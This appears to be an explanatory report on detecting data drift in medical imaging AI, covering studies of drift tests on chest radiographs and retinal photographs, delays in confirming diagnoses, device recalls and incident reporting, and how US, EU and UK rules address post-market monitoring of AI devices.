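Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a hospital could detect drift by tracking accuracy alone. The study used a model that detects 14 findings and 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system near Toronto. The arrival of COVID-19 provided a real shift to test for.

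The model's average AUROC stayed roughly flat through the first wave. A two-sample test that combined image features with the model's outputs did detect the change, but after a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because each batch covered at least 30 days of images.

The flat AUROC doesn't show that the model worked well on COVID-19 cases. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise the disease would not have lowered the AUROC. The AUROC might also have stayed flat because the model still recognised the visible signs, such as cloudy areas in the lungs. Accuracy on a fixed list of findings can't show which explanation is right.

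Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on such a test might notice changes affecting some groups much later than changes affecting others.

Batch size also mattered. With 4,000 images per batch, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never did. A hospital that takes 400 chest radiographs a day collects 4,000 in ten days, but a clinic that takes 20 a day needs more than six months, so the test would be of little use there.

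Average scores across all 14 findings changed by less than 3% when the researchers varied how many patients came from each hospital site. Scores for individual findings changed more but were also noisy. Anyone tracking 14 noisy scores will see many changes that mean nothing, which is one reason to run a single test on the inputs as well.

### Which test works best?

Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs to compare three tests for whether new photographs differ from old ones. The best test trained a second network to tell the two batches apart. If that network does better than guessing on photographs it hasn't seen, the batches must differ. The test needs no diagnoses, because the network learns only which batch each photograph came from.

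With 500 training images and test batches of 500, this method detected every switch to lower-quality photographs or to patients with other eye diseases. Smaller batches made it much less reliable. With batches of 50, it detected the fall in quality only 47% of the time, even with 1,000 training images. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a switch to female patients only, and even then it succeeded 79% of the time. Photographs too poor to interpret were much easier to detect, and about 150 images from each source were enough.

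The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test generally did worse, and it missed a switch to Latin American patients, who already made up most of the original group. But it uses only the deployed model's scores, so a hospital can start without training anything on its new images.

Most of these simulated changes were abrupt and complete. A real clinic's patient population usually changes gradually, and detection rates fell when the simulated change in image quality was smaller. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a test than for predicting how soon it would detect a change.

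*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts to simulated two-month streams of 100 images a day. The charts detected a switch from adults' to children's chest radiographs and a switch from one public collection to another. Both changes are large, and checking the patient's age would reveal the first immediately.

Koch and colleagues stress that an alarm doesn't mean patients are being harmed, though some alarms do coincide with worse performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on radiographs. A sudden switch to another manufacturer's X-ray machine triggered the alarm, and the model's AUROC also fell. In Kore's study, the alarm came with no measured fall in performance. The title of a newer study of chest radiographs,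 *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), reflects the distinction that software may detect a change that doesn't affect the model's task, and a change that does affect the task may still do no harm.

### Waiting for the diagnosis

Even a large fall in sensitivity takes time to confirm. Suppose a model reads 1,000 images a week, ten of which show the disease, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. Of the roughly 40 cases in a month, it would find about 36 at the old sensitivity and 32 at the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten weeks, it would find about 80 of 100 cases instead of 90, which is much stronger evidence. The hospital also has to wait for the last of those patients to receive a confirmed diagnosis.

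Missed cases take longest to confirm, because a false all-clear doesn't normally lead to more tests. An interval cancer may be diagnosed a year or two after screening, possibly at another hospital. Early accuracy figures can therefore look too good. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, recommends monitoring the model's scores and inputs in the meantime and regularly repeating the full evaluation on newly collected patients.

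A hospital can check the AI against radiologists' reports sooner than against confirmed diagnoses, but the reports are a poor check if the radiologists saw the AI's output. In the mammogram studies, radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too, so agreement could rise because radiologists are copying the AI's mistakes. A hospital needs at least a sample of cases that someone has read without AI.

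That sample has to match the current patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women each month. The review gives an accuracy of 89%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the real accuracy falls to 81%, but a review of 90 men and 10 women still gives 89%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that even a hospital with reliable diagnoses should monitor the model's inputs.

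### Reports, recalls and a planned national system

Hospitals also learn of failures when a clinician reports one or a manufacturer recalls a product. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls cover only errors that someone has noticed, so these figures can't show how often devices fail.

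ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. In its announcement, ECRI asks hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. These reports could reveal faults that occur at several hospitals, but someone still has to suspect the software first.

A planned monitoring system could look for problems that nobody has reported. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. In November, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work as developing a framework with US hospitals. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

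Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes a more ambitious system, with nationwide real-time monitoring, 12 months of data and public dashboards. The contract is real, but those details are less certain because they come from a blog and go beyond Schabacker's description. Yesil also reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so no hospital can yet rely on the system to catch a failure.

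### What US rules ask for

The FDA regulates only some of the AI that hospitals use, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For the products it does regulate, the documents most relevant to unfamiliar and deceptive inputs differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, on cybersecurity | Enacted December 2022 | Binding law |
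| Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | January 2025 | None, still a draft in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Updated February 2026 | Recommendations |
| Discussion paper on generative AI | August 2026 | None |

Section 524B covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It requires manufacturers to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after a product goes on sale. The cybersecurity guidance recommends ways to meet that duty, such as identifying likely threats and testing the product's defences. Arnett reports that in February 2026 the FDA also recognised a technical report on security problems specific to machine learning, which manufacturers can use as a reference but don't have to follow.

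The January 2025 draft comes closest to covering the failures described in earlier sections. It lists risks including evasion (adversarial inputs), poisoning (tampering with training data) and performance drift. The draft had only second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will still only make recommendations, but manufacturers usually follow FDA guidance because it describes what reviewers will look for.

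For generative AI, the FDA has gone no further than a discussion paper, dated 18 August 2026. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The FDA is considering a process modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Products would first undergo benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, analytic ability, communication, safety behaviour and performance in new situations, according to Digital Health Insights. The safety tests would be a natural place to check whether a model declines or hands off cases it can't handle.

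The next step would be clinical confirmation. The options listed in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) include running the product on past patients' data, having it process live cases without affecting care, and conducting a prospective study. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for drift.

Monitoring matters more for these products because nobody can test everything a patient might type. The FDA acknowledges that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for conventional testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A product may also depend on another company's language model, which that company can update at any time. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates.

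The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allows for this but that the agency has been reluctant to do it. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing if a product's first errors could kill someone. The evidence from imaging is also a reason for caution, because the alarms came late, needed large batches and didn't show whether patients were at risk.

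Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for fiscal 2027.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Articles 83 to 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation require manufacturers to run a surveillance system throughout a product's life, investigate problems and correct them where necessary. Koch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could build their drift tests into this system, though the regulation doesn't prescribe such tests. After an alarm, the manufacturer would investigate and decide whether the change affects the balance of benefit and risk.

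The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

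In December 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original timetable applied them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 August 2028. It then proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where article 15 would not apply to them directly.

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices, including software, to monitor safety and performance and report serious incidents. These duties are general and include no special test for AI. The NHS can also limit which tools it uses. Yesil's site reports draft guidance that would restrict five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period.

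### Managing a risk or building a safeguard

None of these general rules requires an OOD detector, an adversarial test or a deferral function by name. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest, but its phrase "where appropriate" lets the manufacturer argue for other measures, such as signed images and tighter access controls on the archive. The Act also requires that people be able to override or stop a high-risk system, but this does not require the system to recognise a doubtful case and withhold its answer.

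This flexibility is partly sensible. If a law simply required an OOD detector, manufacturers could comply with one that does no better than guessing on unlisted diseases, like several in the tests described earlier. A more useful law would require manufacturers to publish how their products perform on a stated set of unfamiliar and altered inputs, and how many cases the products defer. Hospitals could then compare products, and manufacturers could still choose the method.

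Device makers mostly oppose new rules for AI monitoring. AdvaMed, a large US trade association, told the FDA that the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. It wants the agency to rely on existing quality rules, which already require manufacturers to handle complaints and monitor feedback. However, complaints reveal only the failures that somebody notices.

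Other companies see monitoring as a way to reach the market sooner. The consultancy Innolitics argues in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that collecting some of the evidence after release would save manufacturers time and money while giving the FDA more data. According to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, the telehealth lobby group ATA Action wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products and supports joint federal and state test schemes. These might resemble Utah's prescription pilot, but with the FDA involved.

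Hospitals and patient groups want stricter monitoring requirements. AHA (2025) told the FDA that existing rules do not fully account for drift and false output, and asked for monitoring standards for vendors, matched to each product's risk. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, argues that any faster route to market must come with strong monitoring.

The dispute is partly about who should monitor the model. The manufacturer can compare many hospitals and change the model, but the hospital has the diagnoses and usually knows first about a new scanner. Neither can measure accuracy properly without the other, so requiring manufacturers to monitor accuracy would achieve little unless hospitals had the staff and systems to send them confirmed diagnoses.

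Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they install a product, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. He also doubts that a clinician's quick look gives much protection unless the hospital checks how often reviewers catch serious errors. A hospital can settle both now, without waiting for the FDA or the EU. If a drift alarm sounds on a Friday evening, someone on duty needs the authority to switch the software off before anyone knows whether the alarm is false.
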